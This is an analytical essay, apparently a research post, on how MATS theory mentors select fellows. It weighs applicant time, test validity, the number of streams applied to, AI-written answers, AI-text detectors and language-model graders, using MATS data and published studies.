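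Theory mentors mostly face the harder of the two tasks, choosing between applicants who all look promising, because MATS screens out the clearly unsuitable ones before streams see them. If the EMBO result carries over, a mentor who spends an extra hour comparing the fourth-best answer with the third may gain very little. Klaus and del Alamo suggested drawing lots among the top candidates. The Volkswagen Foundation has tried a version of this, in which a jury picks 15 to 20 projects and a lottery picks the same number from the remaining good ones. Comparing the two groups also shows how much the jury's judgment adds, because they differ only in how they were chosen. A theory mentor may reasonably hesitate to spend three months on someone picked by lot, but several mentors could each fill one place by lottery and pool the results.

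### What is missing for theorists

MATS didn't separate theory fellows from the rest in any of its comparisons with mentors' ratings, and some of the comparisons probably leave out most theorists. The model of application features dropped anyone with a missing feature, including a coding score, which left 179 of the 275 fellows whom mentors rated in those cohorts. If MATS was still buying the coding test only for its empirical streams, many of the theorists would be among the 96 fellows dropped.

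The closest evidence about theorists comes from references. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that the nine fellows with a referee from an academic science or mathematics department outside AI had an average rating of 7.90, compared with 7.38 for everyone else. Nine people are too few to support a conclusion, and some of them may have been empirical researchers with a physics degree.

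None of these studies links people's answers to conceptual questions, which theory mentors rely on most, with their later work. Reviewers' scores for research independence might overlap with what a good selection question measures, but an applicant can earn a high score by running their own experiments.

MATS may already have the material for a better study. Applicants have been sending written answers to theorists' questions since 2022, and the earliest ones wrote theirs before a language model could do much of the work. If MATS kept the answers and the applicants agreed, graders who didn't know who wrote them could mark them now. Other researchers could judge what the same people have written since. The study should include rejected applicants, who cover a much wider range of ability than fellows do and had no help from the programme. About 85 of them would give a good chance of detecting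 a correlation of 0.3, provided they had stayed in research long enough to produce something to judge.

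## What applicants spend, and what extra hours buy

Until someone does a study like that, theory mentors can only guess how much a longer test improves their choices. The time applicants spend is easier to establish, because two applicants published their hours.

### Two applicants' hours

One applicant kept a log while applying for summer 2024. The other estimated their hours after applying for autumn 2026.

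| Activity | 2024 applicant | 2026 applicant |
|---|---|---|
| First form | Not logged | 2 hours |
| Standard tests | None (reused an old coding score) | 4 hours |
| Written answers for mentors | 6–7 hours | 20–25 hours |
| Follow-up questions and some interview preparation | 9 hours | None |
| Interviews and other preparation | 15 hours | 10 hours |
| Total, as reported | 31 hours | 35–40 hours |

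The 2024 applicant spent about half an hour on written answers for each of 13 mentors. Those mentors sent only three of the applicant's 12 interview invitations. After receiving five offers, the applicant decided that written answers mattered less than expected. Mentors had been most interested in two empirical projects on the applicant's CV.

The 2026 applicant had no machine learning experience on their CV and took the opposite view, that essays are extremely important for people with little background in AI safety. Both could be right if mentors rely on written answers mainly when they can't judge someone from past work. Most theory applicants are probably more like the 2026 applicant. But both applicants got in, and nobody has published comparable records for the much larger number who didn't.

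According to the 2026 applicant, MATS said that a strong response typically takes 45 to 90 minutes, but theirs took closer to 120. It isn't clear whether the 120 minutes covers one answer or everything for one stream. Two hours for each of the 14 questions would total 28 hours, and two hours for each of the nine streams would total 18. The applicant estimated that they spent 20 to 25 hours in all, writing about 4,500 words. The 120 minutes is probably the time they spent on one of their better answers. Much of that time went on thinking through research proposals, so a stricter word limit would have saved the mentors more time than it saved the applicant.

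Mentors could have saved both applicants some preparation time by taking a minute to list the discussion topics and any recommended reading in the invitation, as some of the 2024 invitations did. The 2026 applicant spent ten hours preparing for one 25-minute interview, partly by reading the interviewer's papers, which never came up. The 2024 applicant thought they had read mentors' papers too carefully.

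The 2026 applicant thought 12 hours of writing would be enough for someone like them. If each of the 229 theory-track applicants who reached the streams in summer 2026 had spent that long, the total would have been about 2,750 hours, or 76 hours for each of the track's 36 offers.

### Applying to more streams

MATS doesn't limit how many streams a person can apply to, so applicants also have to decide how many to choose. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* covers 1,059 applicants from summer 2026.

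| Streams applied to | Applicants | Mean composite score | Share that at least one stream ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 1.29 | 5.5% |
| 3–5 | 246 | 1.37 | 18.7% |
| 6–10 | 292 | 2.07 | 17.5% |
| 11–15 | 142 | 2.32 | 26.8% |
| 16–20 | 78 | 2.67 | 29.5% |
| More than 20 | 82 | 2.51 | 23.2% |

MATS's numbers only weakly support its conclusion that applying to more streams has little effect in itself, and that people who apply widely do better mostly because they are stronger applicants. In a model that includes both, the number of streams has a larger weight (0.28) than the composite score (0.19). The first two rows of the table also suggest a real effect, since the two groups have similar composite scores but streams ranked more than three times as many people in the second group.

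It is doubtful that applying to more than five streams helps. People who applied to six to ten had much higher composite scores than those who applied to three to five, but no better chance of success, though the composite is a poor measure of theorists. This fits the 2026 applicant's advice to choose three to five streams. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* also suggests this, reporting that 66 of the 90 people who accepted an offer from a stream on their own preference list joined one of their top three.

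Applications to many streams also take up mentors' time. The table implies about 8,900 applications to streams, which would take nearly 1,500 hours to read at ten minutes each. The 29% of applicants who applied to more than ten streams sent 60% of the applications. A limit of ten, which MATS mentions as a possibility, would have cut the reading by about a quarter.

### What a better test is worth

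A mentor can estimate the value of a better test with a standard formula:

gain per fellow = validity × mean standard score of those chosen.

A standard score is the number of standard deviations by which someone's test score exceeds the average applicant's. The gain is the difference in research performance between the chosen fellows and people picked at random, measured in standard deviations of that performance.

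Suppose a mentor takes three people from 100. If scores are normally distributed, the top 3% have a mean standard score of about 2.27. With a validity of 0.3, the fellows' expected performance is 0.3 × 2.27, or 0.68, standard deviations above the applicant average. With a validity of 0.4 it is 0.91, so the better test adds about 0.23 standard deviations per fellow. That moves the average fellow from roughly the 75th percentile of applicants to the 82nd.

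If the improvement takes eight more hours from each applicant, applicants spend 800 more hours in total. Three fellows working full time for 12 weeks do a total of 1,440 hours of research. Even if each standard deviation were worth as much as an average fellow's whole output, choosing better fellows would add the equivalent of only about 330 hours during the programme. The longer test could still be worthwhile if better fellows go on to do better research for years, or if a few exceptional people account for most of the value, as MATS believes. But mentors get the better fellows and spend none of the 800 hours, so they have a reason to set longer tests than they would if the hours were their own.

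### Asking only the best twenty

A mentor can save applicants time by giving everyone a short test and only the best 20 the long one. Applicants' total extra time then falls from 800 hours to 160. If each long answer takes 20 minutes to read, the mentor reads for about seven hours instead of 33.

The first screen can reject good applicants. Suppose the short test has a validity of 0.3 alone and 0.4 when combined with the long test. If all scores are normally distributed, the first screen removes about one in nine of the people the mentor would have chosen after giving everyone both tests. Their replacements are nearly as good, so the mentor still gets about 0.21 of the 0.23 standard deviations that would be gained by giving everyone the long test too.

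But a poor first screen does much more damage. A quick CV check with a validity of 0.1 removes about three in five of those people and lowers the total gain from 0.91 to about 0.75. This is a bigger problem for theory mentors than for empirical ones, who can tell more from a CV.

For winter 2027, MATS gives its three-to-five-hour coding assessment only to empirical applicants who pass the first screen. On the first form, all applicants write two answers of about 200 to 600 words, and theory applicants may have up to three more questions for their track.

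When MIRI's Technical Governance Team recruited for an eight-week fellowship in early 2026, MIRI decided against splitting the application into stages. The form took 45 to 60 minutes. One reader argued that people who value their time won't spend it on a long application with a low chance of success. The reader suggested asking first for contact details, a CV and links to past work, then general questions about AI progress and the applicant's interests, and finally a longer question chosen from a list.

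MIRI replied that it had considered this and had already shortened the form. It said its reviewers often relied on free-response questions even for a first screen, and that screening would be considerably harder without some of them. A reader then asked why MIRI didn't use a single question and say what it was looking for. The reader argued that otherwise people who already knew would have an advantage and could "Goodhart more", meaning tailor their answers to the grader's criteria without being better candidates.

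MIRI's reply is reasonable if CVs are as weak a guide as in the example above, because losing most of the best applicants is much worse than asking each applicant for an hour of writing. The reader's suggestion of a single question would keep that benefit and take applicants less time. The case for publishing the criteria is stronger when they are hard to fake. MIRI wanted people who "care deeply about existential risk", and anyone told this can write a paragraph expressing deep concern. A theory mentor could more safely announce that marks go to applicants who find a flaw in their own definition, because applicants would still have to find the flaw.

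### When to drop half a test

Mentors can lengthen a test by adding more of the same kind of material. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how much this improves reliability. If one part has a reliability of r, a test made of n equivalent parts has a reliability of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

MATS's research-taste test had two parts, whose scores correlated at 0.64. If the parts are equivalent, 64% of the variance in each score comes from something they share, and the other 36% is error specific to that part. Adding the two scores doubles the shared component, so its variance becomes four times as large (4 × 0.64 = 2.56). The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance only doubles (2 × 0.36 = 0.72). The reliability of the whole test is therefore 2.56 / 3.28, or 0.78.

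Validity rises with the square root of reliability, so a test with only one part would keep √(0.64 / 0.78), or 91%, of its validity. Luck with the shared scenario would inflate the reliability estimate of 0.78, but it affects one part as much as two, so the loss would still be about 9% as long as both parts predict performance equally well.

MATS's results allow a rough check, though only against mentors' choices. The whole test had an AUC of 0.634, which a 9% loss would reduce to about 0.62. The first part alone had an AUC of 0.634 and the second 0.607, an average of 0.62. The confidence intervals are wide, so the close match may be partly luck.

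MATS recommended cutting the test to one part, although it also judged the overlap between the two parts too small to drop one outright. The recommendation looks right. If the summer test took an hour and a half, as the autumn version did, halving it would have saved the 394 applicants who took it about 300 hours in total. The table shows what a mentor choosing three people from 100 would lose by dropping a part, or gain by adding parts, if the two-part test had a validity of 0.30.

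| Equivalent parts | Reliability | Validity | Gain per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.77 |

No amount of extra material of this kind would raise the validity to 0.4, so a mentor who wants that validity has to test something else, perhaps with a task closer to the research.

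Lengthening a test helps more when the test is unreliable, as a single essay often is. If one essay has a reliability of 0.4 and a validity of 0.3, nearly four such essays would raise the validity to 0.4. But a mentor could first add a second reader, which takes no extra time from applicants. With 100 answers at ten minutes each, the second reader would need about 17 hours. Another two-hour essay would take applicants 200 hours in total and add the same 17 hours of reading. A second reader can't correct for a question that happened to suit some applicants better than others, though.

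Mentors may also not read longer answers carefully. One reviewer of MATS applications advised applicants to assume that readers initially spend only a few minutes on each application, and warned that reviewers skim more when responses are longer.

### Who drops out

Hardy, Gibson and colleagues (2017), in *Are Applicants More Likely to Quit Longer Assessments?*, studied 222,772 job-seekers in 69 selection systems. Most of those who quit did so in the first 20 minutes, and applicants were no more likely to quit longer assessments. Fewer quit in systems that gave a longer estimate of the time required, which is a reason for mentors to give generous time estimates. The study is less informative about people who see a 12-hour task like Neel Nanda's and never start it.

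Applicants for research analyst jobs in 2018 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, faced three paid work tests, an interview and usually a three-month trial. Muehlhauser, in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, reports that fewer than 1% explicitly withdrew. That figure leaves out people who stopped replying or who read about the process and didn't apply.

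Who leaves matters more than how many leave. Suppose the better but longer test from the earlier example drives away a random half of the 100 applicants. The mentor then picks three from 50, and the gain per fellow is 0.79, still above the 0.68 from the short test. But if the 50 who left were on average only 0.23 standard deviations better at research than the 50 who stayed, the long test would have no advantage.

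Whether abler applicants are more likely to drop out depends on why people drop out. Some employers see a demanding application as a way to put off people who aren't serious, but it can also put off able ones. Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina (2021), in *The Selection of Talent*, found in an experiment in Ethiopia that abler job-seekers tended to face higher costs of applying. They attribute this to selection over time, presumably because able people who can apply at low cost find jobs sooner.

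In an experiment, an employer in Addis Ababa advertised clerical jobs and offered some callers about $4.50 if they came to a testing session. According to J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia*, the payment raised the share who applied from 41% to about 52%, and the applicants it drew had higher average scores on a cognitive test. Women, unemployed people and those with less experience accounted for most of the improvement.

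Fellowship applicants mostly spend time, so the result applies to them only if able people are also short of time, and some clearly are. The 2026 applicant had about a week to finish the tests and stream answers while doing a software internship. Someone with a full-time job and young children might be just as committed but unable to find 25 hours in that week. A month to answer, which MATS gave in 2022, doesn't reduce the total hours but lets such people spread them out. Mentors who want to measure commitment could ask what an applicant has given up or learned to do this work.

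A more accurate test may also discourage people from applying. *Recruitment and selection in organizations* (Alonso, 2014) uses an economic model to show that a more informative interview can deter applicants and raise the cost of hiring. A mathematician who doubts that they belong in alignment might try a short test with an unpredictable result but avoid a long one that seems certain to show they don't belong. That would be a loss if many such people underrate themselves.

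### Pay, prizes, feedback and shared questions

Paying applicants shifts some of the cost of a long test to mentors. At Dovetail's rate of £200 each, paying 20 applicants instead of 100 would save £16,000, so it makes sense to screen applicants before a paid test. For its Residency, MATS invites only shortlisted applicants to an interview or a paid work test.

Paying applicants helps those who would otherwise have to turn down paid work, but it doesn't give them more free time. One professional with a full-time job and 15 years' experience said that a seven-hour paid test had greatly reduced their motivation to apply for a role that excited them, because they cared more about their time than the payment. A limit on paid hours can discourage applicants from spending too long on a test. When Open Philanthropy paid for up to eight hours on another test in 2018, one applicant took this as a strong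 signal not to spend longer, and finished in two and a half.

Prizes are a poor substitute for pay. If 100 people each spend 12 hours and one wins $5,000, the average is about $4 an hour, and 99 people get nothing. A prize mostly attracts people who expect to win, and people new to a field have little basis for judging their chances.

Feedback would be worth more to many theory applicants, who can seldom check their own answers to open problems. Five minutes of comments on each of 20 long answers would take a mentor less than two hours. Sending scores would take even less time, but the 2026 applicant never learned their score on the research-taste test. MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again and says it often accepts people after many attempts, so knowing which part went badly could save them a lot of wasted effort. But detailed comments make a question harder to reuse, since applicants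 will share them.

Mentors can also save applicants time by sharing questions. Anthropic's mentors use a single application, according to MATS. The 2024 applicant avoided a coding test by submitting a score from an earlier application to Anthropic. Theory streams could share the common question about which research direction interests an applicant. If four streams accepted the same two-hour answer, an applicant to all four would save six hours, and the mentors could compare their marks.

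The mentors would have to agree on a shared question, which might be difficult for a philosopher of AI welfare and mentors who want theorems about neural networks. An applicant who misread it would also do badly with every stream. Muehlhauser thought Open Philanthropy's new work test might have unduly rewarded people who already knew particular ideas, and a shared question with that fault would shut the same newcomers out of all four streams.

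## AI-written answers and AI graders

A shared question does more harm if a language model can answer it well, which may have been true of the research-taste test that many empirical streams shared in 2026. MATS flagged 24 test-takers for misusing AI. Their mean score was 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4 and ten points above the mean for applicants whom streams ranked. Streams ranked only three of the 24, compared with the 11 they would have ranked at the top tier's rate.

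MATS's grading caught these 24 only because somebody noticed the misuse, though MATS concludes that the grading caught the problem. Their answers earned top marks, so nobody could tell from the scores whether a person was a good judge of research or had a good model. Some of the 24 might have scored well without help. If suspicion fell mainly on unusually polished answers, the average for everyone who misused AI would also be lower than 64.

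The figures can't show how many people MATS missed. If MATS caught half, another 24 are among the unflagged applicants. Most of them would probably be in the top tier and could make up as much as two-fifths of its 55 members.

Misuse also distorts the evidence about whether the test works. The test's AUC of 0.634 includes the flagged applicants, who had high scores but few rankings. Excluding them would raise it to about 0.66, by a rough estimate. Undetected misuse could instead inflate the AUC, because a mentor who believes an inflated score may rank the applicant who got it.

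### Rules and detectors

MATS now forbids applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it. MATS monitors for language model use and may disqualify people who break the rule.

In summer 2026, MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one answer that Pangram confidently attributed to AI. On one question that nearly everyone answered, streams ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answer Pangram attributed to AI, compared with 9.7% of those whose answer it classified as human-written.

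MATS says in its overview that reviewers "implicitly penalized" suspected AI text, and recommends a more explicit policy. But in its detailed analysis, it acknowledges that it can't separate a penalty from the effect of weaker writing. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, Pangram's scores predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of only 0.552, so mentors probably weren't penalising suspected AI text heavily at that stage. An informal penalty is unfair in any case, because applicants can't tell whether it applies to using a model to correct their grammar or only to having one write the answer.

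Detectors also flag human writing as AI-generated. MATS warns that false positives are a particular risk for non-native English writers who use ChatGPT or Grammarly for editing. Even a low error rate adds up when people write several answers. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, each applicant writes four, and the errors are independent, about 4% of honest applicants will have at least one flagged answer, or roughly 50 people out of 1,300. Pangram's scores would not help a reviewer find them. On the answer that nearly everyone wrote, all but one of 1,977 applicants got a score close to 0 or 1, and a score that extreme can still be wrong.

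Detectors examine only wording, which is a further problem for theory mentors. An applicant can ask a model for ten objections to a definition, choose the best and explain it in their own words. The applicant wrote the text, but the idea the mentor wanted to test may have come from the model. Detectors are probably also unreliable on proofs, since mathematicians use many of the same stock phrases. A flag is a reason to discuss the answer with the applicant, but it is too weak to justify rejecting them.

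### Take-home proofs

In early 2026 a mentor could still set proof problems that the best public models couldn't solve. Abouzaid and colleagues tested two of these models on many of their ten research questions, each of which had a proof of about five pages or less. Given one attempt, the models struggled to answer many of them. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of expert-level problems. The answers to those problems are numbers or formulas, so the score doesn't directly measure the ability to write proofs.

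Stronger evidence about proofs came the next month, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Problems for applicants are much easier. Vanessa Kosoy's had to be solvable in about a month by someone with other things to do, and a mentor usually knows a solution before setting a problem.

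A correct take-home proof no longer shows that the applicant can prove things. Suppose 100 people apply, 20 of them secretly use a model, and the model always succeeds. If the problem is so hard that only 10% of the 80 honest applicants solve it, 20 of the 28 correct proofs come from the model. A mentor who picks three of those 28 applicants at random will, on average, pick about two who used it. If the problem is easier and half the honest applicants solve it, only 20 of the 60 correct proofs come from the model.

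AI-written answers do the most damage to hard problems, which mentors set to separate very good applicants from good ones. Making a problem harder helps only if the model can't solve it, and by then few applicants could solve it either.

AI models can also answer decision theory questions that have agreed answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 407 multiple-choice questions about situations such as dealing with a near copy of yourself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. A stream like Abram Demski's could still use such questions in an interview, but not in a take-home test.

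### Language models as graders

MATS bans model-written answers but used language models to grade applications in summer 2026. The models did the first screen, produced the ratings used in the composite score, and recommended whether each applicant should advance to each stream. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares these recommendations with the mentors' choices.

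| Model's recommendation | Applications to streams | Ranked by the stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean or strong reject | 803 | 6 | 0.7% |

MATS emphasises that the model had recommended advancing 97.7% of the applications that streams went on to rank, but the model recommended advancing 91% of all applications. Streams ranked 3.0% of the applications it recommended advancing, compared with 2.8% overall. Whether a recommendation was "strong" or "lean" was more informative than whether it was to advance. Treated as a four-level score, the recommendations have an AUC of about 0.64, similar to that of the research-taste test. Mentors could see the recommendations, so some of the agreement may come from mentors following them.

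The model was of little use to theory mentors. It advanced all 80 of Richard Ngo's applicants, so it did not help him choose the 13 he ranked. It rejected 11 of Demski's 60, and Demski's 13 choices all came from the other 49. Across five streams (Ngo's, Demski's, the Alignment Research Center's, Patrick Butlin's, and Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland's), the model rejected 69 of 705 applications, and the mentors ranked none of the 69. They would have ranked about four if the model had rejected people at random within each stream. The rejections therefore seem to be somewhat informative, but skipping those applications would have reduced the reading by only a tenth.

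There is no sign in MATS's data that AI graders favour AI-written text. Applicants with more AI-like text had slightly lower composite scores (a correlation of −0.09). But if weaker applicants rely on AI more, that could hide a preference for AI text.

### How often experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a task closer to a mentor's comparison of answers to an open question. It asked models which of two proposals for empirical AI safety research was better. Fable 5, the best model, matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The other models scored close to chance (50%). In November, Sarah Wang (2026) tested three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found that two scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small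 differences between models could be due to chance.

Baig and colleagues found two faults that would matter in grading applicants. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to in the marking scheme. A grader with this fault would score an answer that accepted the mentor's question above one that showed the question was badly posed, even though the second may be better in theoretical work.

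The human figure needs even more care. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, judged proposals that a model had written. Four of them scored each set of proposals separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair:

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
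|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion, with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale (the final 92 pairs) | 77% |

The 77% agreement rate is for pairs chosen because one researcher was sure of a large difference. On ordinary pairs, two experts working alone agreed barely more often than chance. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than two researchers who have talked to each other.

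Agreement is also different from accuracy. If each pair has a right answer and graders make independent mistakes, two graders who are each right 87% of the time will agree 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). Two equally accurate graders who agree only 53% of the time are each right about 62% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, 53% agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 0.09, which would limit a question's validity to about 0.3 even with a perfect measure of later research.

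Mentors of theorists should do better than this when they read a whole pool of applications. The proposals all came from one model and had survived several rounds of filtering, so they differed less than 60 applicants' answers would. The researchers also worked quickly, spending about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, by one commenter's estimate. But a mentor choosing between the third- and fourth-best answers is also comparing work of similar quality, usually alone and often in less time. Conceptual answers may be even harder to judge, because the mentor can't settle a disagreement by running an experiment.

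The discussions showed that in 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A few minutes' conversation with a second reader can correct both. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much weight to give importance, novelty and tractability. Mentors need not change their mind about these, since the fellow will be working on the mentor's agenda, but applicants should not take a rejection on these grounds as a judgment of their ability.

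### Marking one argument at a time

Graders may agree more when they judge a single objection instead of a whole proposal. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected short positions and critiques of them in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, then rated each critique on criteria such as how central its target was and how damaging it was.

In one of their examples, a philosopher tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. He argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because that premise only reports what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the "ought" comes in with the second premise, since calling all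 her beliefs true includes endorsing her moral ones. The human raters gave that critique between 0.95 and 1.

By August 2026 the dataset had 1,461 arguments. Cooper and colleagues found that human raters agreed with each other more than models agreed with them. Because human ratings contain some noise, they estimated that a perfect grader would score about 85 out of 100 on the dataset. The dataset makes up 60% of their index of conceptual reasoning. The best model scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated ceiling of 91. They loosely expected models to start reaching the dataset's ceiling in about a year. These results are more relevant to theory mentors than those on proposals, and more favourable to AI graders.

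The agreement among the human raters may be somewhat inflated, though, because Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments and several of the other raters were Cooper's co-authors. People who work together can share assumptions that an outsider would question, and Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares might have done so too.

A mentor could still use the method for critique questions. Each applicant would submit two objections to a published proposal, and the mentor would mark how central each objection was and how much of the proposal it refuted. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes for a short critique. At ten minutes each, 120 objections from 60 applicants would take 20 hours. That is twice as long as reading one short answer from each applicant, but another grader would have specific marks to check.

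### What mentors can do instead

Universities have the same problem with application essays. Pioneer Academics' *AI in College Admissions* (2026) lists some of their responses. Sciences Po brought back timed entrance exams, Bowdoin offers live interviews, and Pioneer itself requires a 30-minute interview with a supervised writing task. Pioneer also suggests checking only finalists, borderline cases and suspicious applications when there are too many people to interview.

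A live discussion of the written answer is the easiest of these for a theory mentor to adopt. In the example with 28 correct proofs, suppose that 80% of the applicants who found their own proof can defend it, and 20% of those who used a model can defend the model's proof. Half-hour discussions with all 28 would take the mentor 14 hours and leave about six honest applicants and four who used the model, reducing the dishonest share from 71% to 38%. Some of those four have at least understood a difficult proof. But applicants can get suggested replies from a model during a video call, and an interview favours people who think quickly over those who need a day.

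A supervised test makes it harder for applicants to get hidden help, but it gives them even less time to think. A mentor could partly offset this by sending out unfamiliar definitions a week ahead and letting applicants study them with any tools they like. In the test, which might last two hours, applicants would then work on a new problem about those definitions.

Mentors can also permit AI and grade applicants' judgment, as Neel Nanda does in his empirical stream. Mentors then don't have to detect AI use, and the task resembles the way fellows now work. But it is hard to decide which judgments still belong to the applicant, and recent studies suggest different answers. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.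 *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers the same research communities published in 2026, and found that models had less trouble identifying the directions a community was working on than turning them into the concrete approaches it used.

The two studies used different standards, since one compared models with a single scholar and the other rewarded resemblance to a whole field. Neither dealt with agent foundations. A mentor would learn more by giving the question to the best available model before each round. If the model's answer would have earned a place, the question needs changing. Otherwise, the mentor could publish that answer with the question and give marks only for what applicants add or find wrong. This would also reduce the disadvantage for applicants who can't pay for the best models.

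Judging applicants by their earlier work avoids part of the problem. In MATS's data, Pangram attributed 7% and 12% of the two kinds of writing sample to AI, compared with 33% and 38% of answers to the two empirical questions. A proof or essay from before 2022 is very unlikely to have been written by a model. But fewer applicants will have relevant work that old, because someone who finishes a degree in 2027 may have written only school essays before 2022.

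MATS's theory track already asks for past writing, though for reasons that have little to do with AI. MATS doesn't say whether theory mentors who hold interviews use them to discuss applicants' answers, and no theory mentor seems to have announced a supervised test or a task that allows AI. Dovetail's second interview in 2025 comes closest to a live check, because applicants had to answer an hour of questions about their proposal, most of which a model could have written.
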